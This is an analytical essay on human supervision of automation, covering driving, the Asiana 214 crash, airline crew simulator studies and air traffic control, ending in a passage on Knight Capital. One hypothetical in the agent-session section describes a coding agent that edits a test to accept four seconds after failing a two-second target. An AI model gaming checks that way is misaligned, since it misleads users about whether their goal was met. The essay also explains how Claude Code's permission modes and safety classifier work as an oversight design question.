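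Designers can also deliberately leave a task to the driver. In the version that Monkhouse and colleagues considered, the car can brake to a standstill but will not pull away until the driver presses a button. This is because the radar might miss a pedestrian, and because the driver may have turned to something else while the car was stationary and be unprepared when it moves.

Monkhouse and colleagues used a list of driving tasks that someone else had compiled for manual driving. When they considered more advanced systems, they found two tasks missing from it. Drivers must decide when the automation is suitable and monitor it while it works. Both tasks depend on knowing what a particular car can do, which may not be clear from its labels. For example, Audi offered traffic jam assistance on two models, but only the one with the richer set of sensors could follow a line of cars around a stationary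 object.

Some evidence suggests that adaptive cruise control changes what drivers do above the tracking layer. Strand (2021), in *End-users' Acceptance and Use of Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, surveyed 90 users. They mainly used the system on roads with higher speed limits, and reported that they felt less inclined to overtake and kept to speed limits more often. Deciding whether to overtake belongs to the regulating layer, so a device that only keeps a distance seems to have affected how people choose to drive. But these users liked the system and were describing their own behaviour.

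Larsson (2013), in *Automation and the nature of driving*, found that drivers in a simulator responded more slowly with adaptive cruise control than without it. In records from a field test on real roads, however, drivers responded faster to a car cutting in when the system was on. Larsson's explanation is that drivers on real roads choose when to use the system, so they may use it in different circumstances from those in a simulator.

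If so, the field test doesn't show that the system makes people quicker, because drivers may have switched it on when traffic was easy to follow. The test does suggest that a simulator study can overstate the danger by not letting drivers choose when to use the system. Larsson concluded that researchers should find out how drivers use such a system before choosing measures such as response time.

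Monkhouse and colleagues' analysis covers who does each task but not whether that person has enough time to do it. They expected automation to make drivers slower to re-engage and planned to add the extended control model to study timing, but had not yet done so in 2020.

### Objections to the layers

The boundaries between layers are partly a matter of judgement. Hollnagel and colleagues allowed that checking progress towards the destination may count as monitoring if the driver does it regularly, and as targeting if not. Monkhouse and colleagues put the decision about when to use automation on their strategy level, which is closest to targeting. Yet a driver who turns off adaptive cruise control because it has started to snow keeps the same goal but changes the plan, which looks more like monitoring.

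The model is also qualitative, as Hollnagel and colleagues acknowledged. It can't predict how many seconds a driver will need to take over, or how much extra work a new display will cause. They suggested adding mathematical models of particular functions, mainly on the tracking and regulating layers. This seems sensible for steering, which is easy to measure, but less promising for choosing a goal.

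*A conceptual framework for requirement specification and evaluation of active safety functions* (2011) introduced "situational control", the degree of control that a driver and vehicle jointly exert over how a traffic situation develops. The concept was meant to give engineers a basis for test scenarios, performance measures and pass or fail criteria, but the paper offered only initial ideas.

The theory does not require exactly four layers. Woltjer and colleagues tried three and five before agreeing on four for their first study of airline crews. In the second, they renamed targeting "goal setting" and monitoring "planning", and later split planning into short-term and long-term. They also thought an analyst needs considerable knowledge of flying and aircraft systems to apply the model usefully.

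In a 2005 passage that Woltjer and colleagues quote, Hollnagel and Woods wrote that assuming multiple layers is crucial to the approach, but the specific number of layers is not. This is a fair defence of the main idea, since a driver clearly steers and plans at the same time, however many layers the model has.

But this flexibility can make judgments of control inconsistent. If effective control means control on every layer, adding a fifth layer adds another way for control to fail. Two analysts could disagree about whether a driver was in control during the same drive only because they had divided the work differently. They can reduce this problem by agreeing on the layers, with examples of what belongs to each, before they examine the drives they want to compare.

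## Asiana flight 214 and confusion about automation modes

Adaptive cruise control has only a few settings, but an airliner's automation has many modes, which determine what it controls and how it responds to the pilots. A button can have different effects in different modes, and the automation sometimes changes mode without a direct command. Mode confusion is a supervisor's false belief about which mode the automation is in. It contributed to the crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. Three of the 291 passengers died.

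### Automation surprise

In the early 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied how airline pilots used the flight management system, a computer that stores the route and guides the autopilot along it. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) combined a study of pilots' everyday experience with an experiment on how well pilots understood the system and kept track of it. In 1997, Sarter, Woods and Billings wrote about "automation surprises", in which the automation does something the crew did not expect or fails to do something they expected.

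Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, explain how such a surprise develops. It starts when the crew expect the automation to do something other than what it is set up to do. This can happen because a pilot made a wrong entry, or because the automation changed its own mode based on its internal logic and sensor inputs. The crew notice nothing wrong until later, for example when the aircraft flies through the altitude where they expected it to level off.

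Woods and Sarter found that crews usually noticed the problem from the aircraft's behaviour, not from the displays of the automation's state. In control-cycle terms, the crews relied on feedback that came late, sometimes too late for them to recover.

They concluded that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users have gaps in their understanding of how it works, and it gives them weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Their evidence came from simulator studies, surveys, incident reports and conversations with pilots and instructors. It supports the general pattern but does not show how much each condition contributes. Most of the breakdowns they knew of had no significant consequences.

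### Seventy-two seconds in hold mode

The pilot flying the Asiana aircraft was an experienced captain who was learning to fly the 777. The captain beside him was on his first flight as an instructor, and a first officer sat behind them as an observer.

Two automatic systems could help the pilots control speed. The autopilot can raise or lower the nose, and the autothrottle can move the thrust levers. In speed mode, the autothrottle adjusts the thrust to keep the speed the pilots have selected. In hold mode, it does not move the levers, so despite the mode's name, it does not hold the speed.

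The approach had started to go wrong before the autothrottle entered hold mode. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the sequence in its full report, which Albright quotes at length in a case study for pilots. The runway's electronic glide path was out of service, so the crew had to judge their descent without it. About 14 nautical miles out, they were close to the right height. The controller then told them to keep to 180 knots until five miles from the airport. When the trainee selected a lower speed, the autopilot raised the nose to slow the aircraft, which then descended less steeply. At five miles it was about 400 feet too high.

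This left the crew with a difficult task. Test pilots from Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tried the approach in a simulator from the same point and could not stabilise it by 500 feet without exceeding Asiana's limits on the rate of descent.

The trainee then selected a mode called flight level change, apparently to descend faster. In this mode the aircraft climbs or descends to the altitude the crew have selected. He had recently selected 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing and climb away (a go-around). The aircraft was at about 1,550 feet, so the automation began a climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In flight level change, overriding the levers by hand puts the autothrottle into hold mode.

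| Seconds before impact | Event | Airspeed in knots |
|---|---|---|
| 84 | The trainee selects flight level change, and the autothrottle starts to add thrust | 172 |
| 77 | The levers reach idle, and the autothrottle changes to hold mode | 165 to 169 |
| 72 | The trainee selects the final approach speed of 137 knots | 165 |
| 35 | The aircraft passes 500 feet with the levers still at idle | 137 |
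| 27 | The speed falls below the reference landing speed | 132 |
| 18 | The aircraft passes 200 feet, where the instructor later recalled noticing the low speed | About 120 |
| 11 | A caution alert sounds at 124 feet | 114 |
| 7 | The instructor says "speed" and pushes the levers forward, and the autothrottle leaves hold mode about two seconds later | About 110 |
| 0 | The aircraft hits the seawall | 106 |

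For the first 42 seconds in hold mode, the loss of automatic speed control had no obvious effect, because the crew wanted to slow to 137 knots and a working autothrottle would probably have kept the levers near idle too. The effect became visible only when the speed fell below 137 knots. Tests showed that a go-around begun 11 seconds before impact would probably have kept the aircraft off the ground, so the crew had about 24 seconds in which they could have noticed the problem from the airspeed and still recovered.

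The crew was busy during this time. *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports a talk by two NTSB investigators, William Bramble and Roger Cox. Bramble said the crew had to prompt the controller for a landing clearance and complete a checklist, while the trainee tried to slow the descent and stay on the right path. The instructor took about 17 seconds to detect the low speed, and the trainee took at least 24. These figures are consistent with counting from the moment the speed reached 137 knots.

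The displays showed the change to hold mode, with a green box around the word for ten seconds, but none of the three pilots recalled seeing it. The instructor was probably attending to the flaps when the trainee selected flight level change, and the trainee did not announce his selection, although Asiana's procedures required him to.

The crew also came within one switch of accidentally restoring automatic speed control. Each pilot had a flight director, which displays guidance on where to point the aircraft. During visual approaches, Asiana's pilots had an informal habit of turning both flight directors off and then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. Boeing's 777 manuals did not mention this habit, according to the slides in NTSB's *Operational Factors*. On flight 214, the instructor was the monitoring pilot, and he turned off only the trainee's flight director. With the autopilot disconnected,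 having both off at once would have returned the autothrottle to speed mode, according to NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

### What the pilots believed

The trainee told investigators he believed the autothrottle would always maintain the selected speed while it was on. He thought it would resume control after he released the levers and add full thrust if the aircraft became too slow. He compared this to a protection on the Airbus A320, which he had flown before. He admitted that he was not confident in his understanding of the 777's automation.

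Investigators described much the same sequence of actions to several of Asiana's instructor captains, who also disagreed about what the autothrottle would do. Two correctly said that the autothrottle would stay in hold mode, one said that it would push the levers forward again, and another did not know. Asiana's chief 777 pilot knew that hold mode offered no protection against low speed. He said this was in the manual but not in the training curriculum.

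Woods and Cook's *Perspectives on Human Error* reviews experiments in which people who knew of a bad outcome judged the same decisions more harshly and overestimated what others could have known beforehand. Hindsight likewise makes it easy to conclude after a crash that three pilots should have noticed a word on a screen. The best evidence that the system was confusing therefore comes from before the crash. In 2010 an FAA test pilot with 500 hours in the 777 was alarmed when the autothrottle of a Boeing 787, which had nearly the same logic as the 777's, failed to maintain speed in hold mode.

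NTSB board member Robert Sumwalt described this episode in a partial dissent. He wrote that Boeing then clarified the 787's manuals but did nothing for the 777. His claim about the 777 seems too strong, because a simulator instructor said he had learned about the limitation from a 2012 update to that plane's manual.

The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* lists four probable causes: the crew mismanaged the descent, unintentionally turned off automatic speed control, monitored the airspeed poorly and started the go-around too late. It lists the complexity of the automation and its inadequate description by Boeing and Asiana as contributing factors, along with fatigue, poor communication, weak supervision by the instructor and inadequate training in visual approaches. Sumwalt gave more weight to the trainee's false expectation, which he thought had created the conditions for the crash.

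### The accident layer by layer

This interpretation applies the extended control model, which the NTSB did not use. Control first weakened on the monitoring layer, where the crew should have compared their height with the planned descent. The trainee tried to correct this on the regulating layer by choosing another mode and then pulling back the levers. Together, these actions ended automatic speed control on the tracking layer.

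Five seconds later, he selected 137 knots. The regulating layer was now setting a target for a tracking loop that had stopped. The instructor's flight director still used that speed to show where to point the nose, but nothing was adjusting the thrust to reach it. On the monitoring layer, neither pilot noticed the change until the aircraft was very low.

The targeting layer also matters, because a go-around would have replaced the goal of landing with that of climbing away safely. Bramble said each pilot seems to have believed the other was responsible for starting the go-around. The trainee also feared failing his training flight if the lights beside the runway showed he was far too low. That fear gave him a reason to raise the nose, which slowed the aircraft further.

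Much of this only renames the NTSB's findings. "Unintended deactivation of automatic airspeed control" already describes the loss of the tracking loop, and "inadequate monitoring of airspeed" describes part of the failure on the monitoring layer. The NTSB also explains more than the model, which doesn't specifically account for fatigue or for why the trainee thought a 777 worked like an Airbus.

The layers do make it easier to see that the connection between two of them broke, while the pilot could go on entering targets as if it were intact. In the driving examples, a disturbance on one layer led to changes on the next. Designers could check for such breaks by listing the automatic loops that each command stops and asking how the operator would find out that a loop has stopped before the process drifts. Woods and Sarter's point about weak feedback leads to a similar check, so the extended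 control model is helpful here but not essential.

### Complacency or misunderstanding?

The NTSB attributed the poor monitoring partly to "automation reliance", which suggests a rival explanation in which pilots trust the automation too much and stop paying attention. Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a general model of this kind in 2010. In their model, people grow more complacent as long as nothing contradicts their trust in the automation. They pay less attention to it and lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening. A single contradiction may then reduce their trust considerably.

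Rankin, Woltjer and Field offered an alternative in 2016, building on Hollnagel and Woods's work. In their model, pilots are surprised when what they see no longer fits their current understanding. The main problem is a gap in what they know about the automation in that situation.

In *Models of Automation Surprise*, De Boer and Dekker (2017) compared the two models by surveying 200 airline pilots in the Netherlands. They asked the pilots to recall the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", and 180 described an event. De Boer and Dekker thought the results favoured the second model on three points, but the support is weaker than they suggest.

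The result on trust is the strongest. Of the 180 pilots, 106 reported no loss of trust after the surprise, and only 17 rated their loss in the top half of a six-point scale. This is evidence that one contradiction does not usually destroy trust, which is compatible with Parasuraman and Manzey's claim that it may.

De Boer and Dekker also argued that if complacency were to blame, pilots would often need an alarm or a colleague to alert them to the problem. Of the pilots who answered the survey's question about how the problem was discovered, 89% had noticed it themselves. But the survey asked about moments when pilots had been surprised, so it would have missed many problems that a colleague corrected first, and all those that nobody noticed.

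The answers about causes are harder to interpret. Pilots could choose several causes, and for 63% of events they chose a system malfunction. De Boer and Dekker counted these answers as poor understanding, because aircraft systems seldom break. That is plausible, but a pilot who had stopped watching a system might also think it had malfunctioned.

They reported that excessive trust made up 12% of the 315 causes chosen and lost situation awareness 8%, which equal 21% and 14% of the 180 events. Their 19% figure for lack of knowledge about aircraft systems appears to be a share of events already. If so, pilots blamed excessive trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge.

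The survey also provides little evidence about accidents, because about 90% of the events did not put the aircraft into an undesired state and only one led to damage. De Boer and Hurts's earlier analysis of the same survey, *Automation surprise*, estimated that each pilot had about three surprises a year, rarely with serious consequences.

Both explanations seem to apply to flight 214. The trainee had little reason to watch the airspeed closely if he believed the autothrottle was controlling it. Bramble added that people generally monitor automated values less when their manual work increases. Telling pilots to be more vigilant would not have corrected the false belief, and correcting it might not have been enough for a tired crew with too much to do.

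The NTSB's remedies addressed both problems. Its *Safety Recommendation* (2014) called for training on when the autothrottle does not protect against low speed, and for a review of how the 777's automation controls speed. It also called for work on low-energy alerts suited to the phase of flight, since the existing low-speed alert was designed for cruising. Cox said in Business Insurance's *US investigators propose review of flight controls after Asiana crash* that low-speed protection in the autothrottle's hold mode would probably have added thrust 20 seconds before impact. Such protection would help both complacent and misinformed crews.

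### Permission modes in coding agents

Coding agents have modes too. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the mode determines how much checking happens before the agent acts. In manual mode, the program shows a permission prompt unless the user has written a rule that allows the command. In plan mode, the agent proposes a plan for the user to approve before it makes changes. In auto mode, a separate automated classifier reviews each action and blocks those that seem dangerous. Bypass mode skips the permission checks.

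Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the modes treat the user's rules differently. Suppose a developer grows tired of prompts and allows every command that starts with "python". A Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere, so this rule permits almost anything. Auto mode suspends such broad rules because they would let these commands skip the classifier. But the rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user switches to another mode.

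Weeks later, the developer begins a delicate task and switches from auto to manual mode to be more careful. Python commands now run without a prompt or the classifier's review. The developer wanted more control but has less over these commands, much as the trainee on flight 214 took hold of the thrust levers and lost automatic speed control. The example is invented, but such rules are common. Anthropic found that by June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and many of these rules were about as broad as the developer's.

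Users have other opportunities to lose track of the mode:

- The classifier never approves some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who really wants one can leave auto mode for it, and may then forget to switch back.
- After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the program returns to manual approval by itself. Anthropic's article does not specify whether the broad rules also return at that point.
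- In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans but left existing choices in place. Someone with two accounts could therefore start in different modes.

The absence of a prompt is also ambiguous. The classifier may have approved the action, a rule may have allowed it, or the session may be in bypass mode. A label showing the current mode would help, but the 777 had one and the pilots were still confused about the mode.

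*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) lists better feedback and forcing functions among the remedies for mode errors. A forcing function prevents people from continuing until they have done something necessary. For example, when a user leaves auto mode, the program could list the broad rules about to take effect again and ask which ones to keep. This would add another prompt, but only when the user has already chosen to change how the agent works.

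So far, this argument is based on how the modes work, not on recorded mistakes. Anthropic's figures cover what users approve and how often sessions cause harm, but not whether users knew which mode they were in. Researchers could test this by pausing real sessions at random and asking the developer to name the current mode and predict whether a particular command would run, trigger a prompt or be blocked. They would then compare the answers with the program's settings. The prediction matters more than the name, since a developer could read "manual" correctly from the screen and still not know that an old rule was back in force.

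## Airline crews in simulators: measuring control layers

Woltjer and colleagues gave airline crews the same unexpected failures in a flight simulator, coded each crew's activities by control layer, and compared the results with separate ratings by industry experts. This method is more systematic than assigning the events of a crash to layers, where the analyst already knows the outcome and has only one crew to study.

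The study appeared in 2026, but the flights took place about a decade earlier as part of Man4Gen, a European project on how pilots take manual control of highly automated airliners. An early report from the project, *Experimental Investigation of Flight Crew Strategies in Handling Unexpected Events* (Field, Woltjer and colleagues, 2015), had already applied both of Hollnagel and Woods's models.

### Two difficult flights

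Twelve crews flew a simulated four-engine Boeing 747-400 at the end of a long flight. A strong wind shift forced them to abandon their first approach and climb away for another attempt. During the climb, the autopilot stopped following the selected heading, so they had to steer by hand. Birds then hit the aircraft. One engine failed, and two others surged and stalled until the crews reduced thrust on them. The crews could return to land at once or first stabilise the aircraft and find out what was wrong.

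Ten other crews flew a twin-engine Airbus A330 out of Amsterdam, although the published tables cover only nine. About nine minutes after take-off, the oil in one engine began to overheat. If the crew did nothing for two minutes, they received a warning to shut that engine down. Lightning then caused a fault in the other engine's thrust lever and left the autothrust working only in certain modes. The scenario's designers had invented the autothrust fault, so it was not in the manuals.

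Meanwhile, thunderstorms were approaching Amsterdam, which had strong crosswinds and was likely to close soon. The crew could return there, which was more practical for the airline, or divert to an airport with better weather.

### From recordings to layer codes

The researchers transcribed the video and audio recordings, then had to decide what each layer meant in a cockpit. Three of them began with two of the 747 crews, working independently. Once they had settled on four layers, they wrote down the scheme and extended it as they applied it to the other crews, until all three agreed on the coding. The scheme included examples such as these:

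| Layer | Activities on the 747 flights |
|---|---|
| Targeting | Considering another runway or airport, anticipating a go-around with damaged engines |
| Monitoring | Replanning the flight path, collecting weather information, dividing up the work |
| Regulating | Selecting a heading or speed, carrying out an engine procedure |
| Tracking | Moving the thrust levers, watching the current heading or engine values |

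A coder can't always identify the control layer from a pilot's words alone. A pilot who reads out an engine value may be checking whether a procedure is working, which belongs to the regulating layer, or whether the aircraft can reach another airport, which belongs to the monitoring layer.

Two of the raters also assigned a control mode to each phase of the flight. They relied mainly on three of Hollnagel and Woods's four criteria because they found the fourth, the number of goals, hard to apply.

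For the A330 flights, the researchers used a transcription program that recorded when each remark began and how long it lasted. They sorted the activities into twelve general types as well as four layers. They renamed the top two layers "goal setting" and "planning", which were closer to aviation vocabulary. The later split into long-term and short-term planning covered both layers. Choosing an airport or asking about its weather counted as long-term, and planning the next part of the descent counted as short-term.

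Three industry experts separately rated each crew against a list of desirable actions and decisions, such as reducing thrust on a surging engine. A crew's score was the percentage of these it carried out.

### Crew 6 and crew 12

The researchers had time to describe the patterns and control modes of only nine of the twelve 747 crews. They chose five with low expert scores and four with high ones. Crews 6 and 12 were near the two extremes:

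| | Crew 6 | Crew 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Engines: pattern | Evaluated, acted, evaluated again, acted again, then reviewed the situation | Acted immediately, with little evaluation |
| Engines: control mode | Between tactical and strategic | Opportunistic, then scrambled |
| Engines: expert score | 71% | 14% |
| Second approach: pattern | Evaluated, double-checked and followed decisions through across the layers | Acted without evaluating first and did not discuss information |
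| Second approach: control mode | Between strategic and tactical | Mostly scrambled |
| Second approach: expert score | 75% | 13% |

The experts' list had seven items for the engines and eight for the second approach. Crew 6 completed five of the engine items and six of the approach items, and crew 12 completed one of each.

Both crews faced the same engine failures, but crew 6 made time to deal with them. Crew 12 had just enough time while flying parallel to the runway, then turned early towards its final approach and left itself too little.

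The crews also used the autopilot differently. Crew 6 had switched it off before the fault appeared. During the second approach, the crew decided to reduce its workload (monitoring layer), then switched the autopilot on and checked its performance (regulating layer). Crews 10 and 12 switched the autopilot off after it failed and never reconsidered. Leaving it off after seeing it fail was hardly a sign of poor control, and crew 10 was among the best of the nine crews.

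Woltjer and colleagues found that better crews moved often and regularly between layers. For example, a crew might notice an engine surging on the tracking layer and reduce its thrust on the regulating layer. The crew would then work out on the monitoring layer how the loss of power affected the flight path, and consider on the targeting layer whether the runway was still suitable. It would turn any new decisions into speeds and settings for the lower layers. The weaker crews tended to make plans they did not carry out, or to notice problems without changing their plans.

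### Brussels or Amsterdam

Four of the nine A330 crews flew to Brussels and four returned to Amsterdam. The ninth, crew 104, tried twice to land at Amsterdam before going to Brussels. The researchers compared what crews did just after they gave up the planned flight with what they did just before they chose where to land. They counted goal setting as planning. They counted regulating or tracking activities as actions if those activities directly changed the situation.

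| Period | Measure | Landed at Brussels | Landed at Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes after giving up the planned flight | Share of activities that were planning | 76.4% | 51.8% |
| Five minutes before deciding where to land | Share of activities that were planning | 88.5% | 61.7% |
| Between these two periods | Number of planning activities | 23 | 90 |

In the minutes covered by the final percentages, 29 of the Amsterdam group's 47 activities were planning, compared with 23 of 26 for Brussels. Amsterdam's percentage was lower because its crews also took 18 actions, against three for Brussels, so the lower percentage does not show that they planned too little.

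The Amsterdam crews were probably busier because some of them decided late. A crew still choosing an airport while descending towards one must also manage its speed and prepare to land. The lower share of planning may therefore be a result of deciding late rather than the cause of a bad decision.

The Amsterdam crews also did much more planning between the two periods, so the amount of planning cannot explain the difference. The researchers identified four strategies in what the crews were planning. The Brussels crews used two similar ones, gathering information early and considering how it would affect the rest of the flight. They also reached a decision much sooner.

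Some of the Amsterdam crews concentrated on the engines, the descent and the nearby weather. They discussed where to land only when they were close to Amsterdam, and the bad weather there surprised them again. Others quickly chose Amsterdam based on limited information, such as its weather report, without considering another airport.

### Getting stuck on one layer

Woltjer and colleagues describe the crews that kept planning the next few minutes as "getting stuck". These crews worked hard and may have handled each immediate problem sensibly, but they did not ask early enough whether Amsterdam was still a good destination. This differs from the mode confusion on flight 214, because a crew can get stuck without holding any false belief about the automation.

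A crew can also get stuck on the higher layers. The researchers labelled the way 747 crew 5 managed its engines "discussion and inaction". The crew talked at length without settling on the engines' condition or what to do, which left it too little time to act. It scored 29%, and the raters placed it between the scrambled and opportunistic modes, so discussion alone was evidently not enough for a high control mode.

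The researchers recommended more training with surprising combinations of failures, including cases where no procedure fits or several do. They also wanted displays and procedures that help crews understand a technical fault and its likely consequences. Both recommendations are sensible, but the study tested neither.

### How far the codes agree with the experts

In the 747 study, crews in higher control modes generally had higher expert scores. The researchers plotted this relationship but did not test it statistically, because the steps on the two scales are not comparable. A rank correlation avoids this problem. Calculated from the published tables, it is about 0.7 for the engines and 0.9 for the second approach, where 1 would mean both measures put the crews in the same order.

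Both figures probably overstate the relationship among crews in general. The sample had only nine crews, and leaving out those with middling scores tends to raise a correlation. The raters may also have known which crews had done well. One of them, Field, was the lead author of an earlier paper on the expert ratings. Woltjer and colleagues describe the two analyses as independent, but they used the expert scores to choose the nine crews.

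The two measures also overlap. Crews score on six of the experts' eight items for the second approach by collecting, reviewing or discussing information. Thorough evaluation also counts towards a higher control mode, so a crew that reviews its options aloud scores better on both measures. Only one of the seven engine items, saying aloud that an engine has surged or stalled, is mainly about talking. The correlation was lower for the engine items, which would be expected if the overlap had inflated the correlation for the second approach, but with nine crews the difference could easily be chance.

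Some crews did not fit the pattern. Crews 1, 8 and 10 each scored 57% on the engine task, but the raters considered crew 8 opportunistic, crew 1 tactical and crew 10 mainly strategic. Crew 11 was opportunistic on the engine task but between tactical and strategic on the second approach, even though the two tasks largely overlapped in time. Assigning the whole crew a single control mode would have hidden this difference, so it makes sense to code simultaneous tasks separately.

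The A330 comparison is partly circular. The researchers grouped crews by six expert items about anticipation, one of which was to avoid landing at Amsterdam. Without that item, the Brussels crews completed three to five of the remaining five items, and the other crews completed two or three. The Brussels crews still did better overall, but the groups are no longer clearly separated.

The researchers also found no clear pattern when they plotted short-term and long-term planning over time. They identified the four strategies from a closer reading, after grouping the crews by score. This is a reasonable way to develop a hypothesis, but testing it would require new crews.

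The results show that assessments based on two partly similar ideas of good crew work tend to agree. Even a strong correlation would not show that crews with higher control modes fly more safely. Woltjer and colleagues criticise expert checklists for comparing people's actions with predefined expectations without explaining those actions, but they used one to support their models because they had no other measure of performance.

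*Training Sensemaking for the Modern Flight Deck* (Mohrmann and Field, 2017) reports a later Man4Gen experiment that provides some evidence on whether training can produce such behaviour. The scenario was almost identical to that of the A330 study. The training taught crews to gain time first, then resolve uncertainties, then plan for what might go wrong. Seven crews received only the training, four received the training and a display of risks, and three had neither.

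Training alone did not produce the intended behaviour and sometimes had the opposite effect. The display did lead crews to plan more for contingencies. Crews that managed their time efficiently at the start, and then spent longer on uncertainties and contingencies, tended to perform better, but these correlations were not significant after correction for the number of tests. With three untrained crews for comparison, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit of training, but it gives little reason to assume that describing good control to people will make them exercise it.

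### The Joint Control Framework

Lundberg and Johansson developed the Joint Control Framework partly to show whether the crew had suitable information for each decision, which counting activities by layer does not show. Its notation, the Score, has six parallel lines that run from left to right through time, one for each level. The analyst marks three kinds of point (information, decision and action), each on the line for its level.

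The lowest line is for individual objects and physical actions, the second for carrying out a plan in the present circumstances, and the third for general plans and procedures. These roughly match the tracking, regulating and monitoring layers of the extended control model. Lundberg and Johansson split the model's targeting layer into a line for trade-offs and a line for overall goals. They also added a sixth line, for recognising the kind of situation, which has no counterpart in the model.

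They tried the notation on an air traffic controller clearing an aircraft to land. The controller reads the aircraft's position on the radar (information on the lowest line) and recognises that it is ready to land (a decision on the highest line). The controller then checks the wind and compares it with the landing plan on the third line. Finally, the controller looks along the runway several times, decides that it is clear, and gives permission to land. The displays supply only low-level facts, so the controller has to work out what they mean.

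In a second example, an operator supervises drones over a city. The operator sees congestion on a coloured map and can set a limit for it. The automation then decides which drones may take off. Information, decision and action are all on the fourth line. Without the map, the operator would have to judge congestion from the movements of individual drones. With the map but no way to set a limit, the operator would have to work out which drones to stop.

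By the same analysis, a permission prompt showing one command gives information and a choice on the lowest line. But deciding whether the command fits the plan or the goal belongs on the third or fifth line. This is an interpretation, since the framework's two examples came from air traffic management.

Lundberg and Johansson had not measured how much work the method takes or tested it through a complete design project. They expected analysts to need software for long episodes. Linköping University's *Human-AI/Automation Joint Control* describes an editor, still in development, for the framework. It also describes ship and air traffic simulators with eye trackers.

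### Air traffic control and unspoken goals

The crews in the two studies kept the same aircraft throughout, while air traffic controllers regularly pass aircraft to one another. In 2013, Kontogiannis and Malakis adapted the extended control model to air traffic control, drawing on earlier research, field studies and observations of controllers. In their account, controllers must keep control of their own actions, transfer control, coordinate with others, and find a new way of working when control breaks down. They treated incidents as failures to adapt these strategies and intended their account for debriefing controllers. It is broader than the cockpit coding scheme, but it is not a measurement scale.

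In *Co-constructing safety*, Gyles and Bearman (2025) came closer to measurement with a similar division into goals, plans and actions. They studied 27 reports of incidents in which at least two controllers had dealt with aircraft that were too close together, or might become so. Gyles, an experienced air traffic investigator, listed each action with its time, then identified the plan and the main goal behind it. He looked for the moment when the goal changed from efficiency to safety.

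A second researcher coded six of the reports. The two coders' agreement was good, with a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.8. This is more informative than the full consensus in the cockpit study. Raters who discuss cases until they agree may produce better codes, but their final agreement does not show how often they would have disagreed working alone.

Gyles and Bearman found 27 changes of goal that involved communication between controllers. They judged that a controller had voiced the change itself in only one case, and inferred 13 of the others from a new plan and 13 from a new action. The one explicit case was still rather indirect. A controller who was about to receive two aircraft warned the controller handing them over that the aircraft were getting closer, and told him to "do something before they call". Neither controller mentioned safety. Goals are therefore the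 hardest part of such a record to code, although the targeting layer depends on them.

### What coding an agent session would require

To code a session with an AI agent, researchers would need records of both the agent's work and the supervisor's:

| Record | What a coder could learn | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Tool requests and results, with times | What the agent did and how fast | Why it did it |
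| The agent's written plans and messages | The steps and goals it stated | Whether they governed its actions |
| The supervisor's instructions and interruptions | Goals, limits and changes to them | Decisions the supervisor never typed |
| Permission prompts, with their text, answer and response time | What the supervisor could know when deciding | How carefully the supervisor thought |
| Permission mode and rules in force | Which actions could run without a prompt | What the supervisor believed about the mode |
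| Screen recording and gaze | What the supervisor looked at | Whether the supervisor understood it |

Pilots work in pairs and tell each other what they see and intend, and the cockpit researchers drew much of their material from this talk. A developer working alone with an agent may say nothing for ten minutes, and the agent's log would look the same whether the developer was reading every change or had left the desk.

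Gaze data could distinguish these cases but would not show what the developer was thinking. Researchers could ask developers to think aloud, although this might make them more careful than usual. They could also replay the session and ask about particular moments, but developers who knew how it had ended might misremember what they had expected.

Goals would be as hard to code as they were in the air traffic study. Suppose a developer asks an agent to make a web page load within two seconds. The agent fails several times, then edits the test to accept four seconds. In the log, this looks like an ordinary file change, which a coder might place on the regulating layer. But the agent has in effect replaced the goal, so the change also belongs on the targeting layer. To notice this, a coder would have to compare each action with the original request.

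Timing might replace some of the human judgement. In *Measuring Temporal Awareness for Human-Aware AI*, Gray, Yong and colleagues tested 21 people on a task with several timed demands and suggested that their awareness of timing could help classify their control mode. *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) used people's behaviour and the state of a chess game to model when they took more or less control from an AI partner. These methods are promising for detecting changes in control, but a quick approval is not always careless, so researchers would still need to check the classifications against other evidence.

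The cockpit study also suggests a way to organise the work. Researchers could build a coding scheme on a few sessions, then have two people apply it separately to new ones and report how closely they agreed before discussing their codes. They should judge the outcome by a measure that does not reward talking, such as whether the software passes tests that the agent never saw and whether any data was lost. The coders should not know these results.

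Woltjer and colleagues treated the pilots and the automation as one system, which suited their question. A study of oversight must also record whether the agent or the supervisor carried out each activity. With accurate times for the activities of both, researchers could find the first visible sign that an agent was going wrong and count the actions it completed between that sign and the supervisor's response.

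## Knight Capital: fast automation and slow supervisors

Fast automation can complete a great many actions before a person responds to the first sign of trouble. On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost over $460 million after its software flooded the stock market with unwanted orders for about 45 minutes while staff looked for the cause.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under a rule on brokers' access to the market.

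### An old function starts up again

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. It had once used a function called Power Peg, which sent small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code without testing whether Power Peg still worked. After that change, Power Peg would send orders indefinitely if activated.

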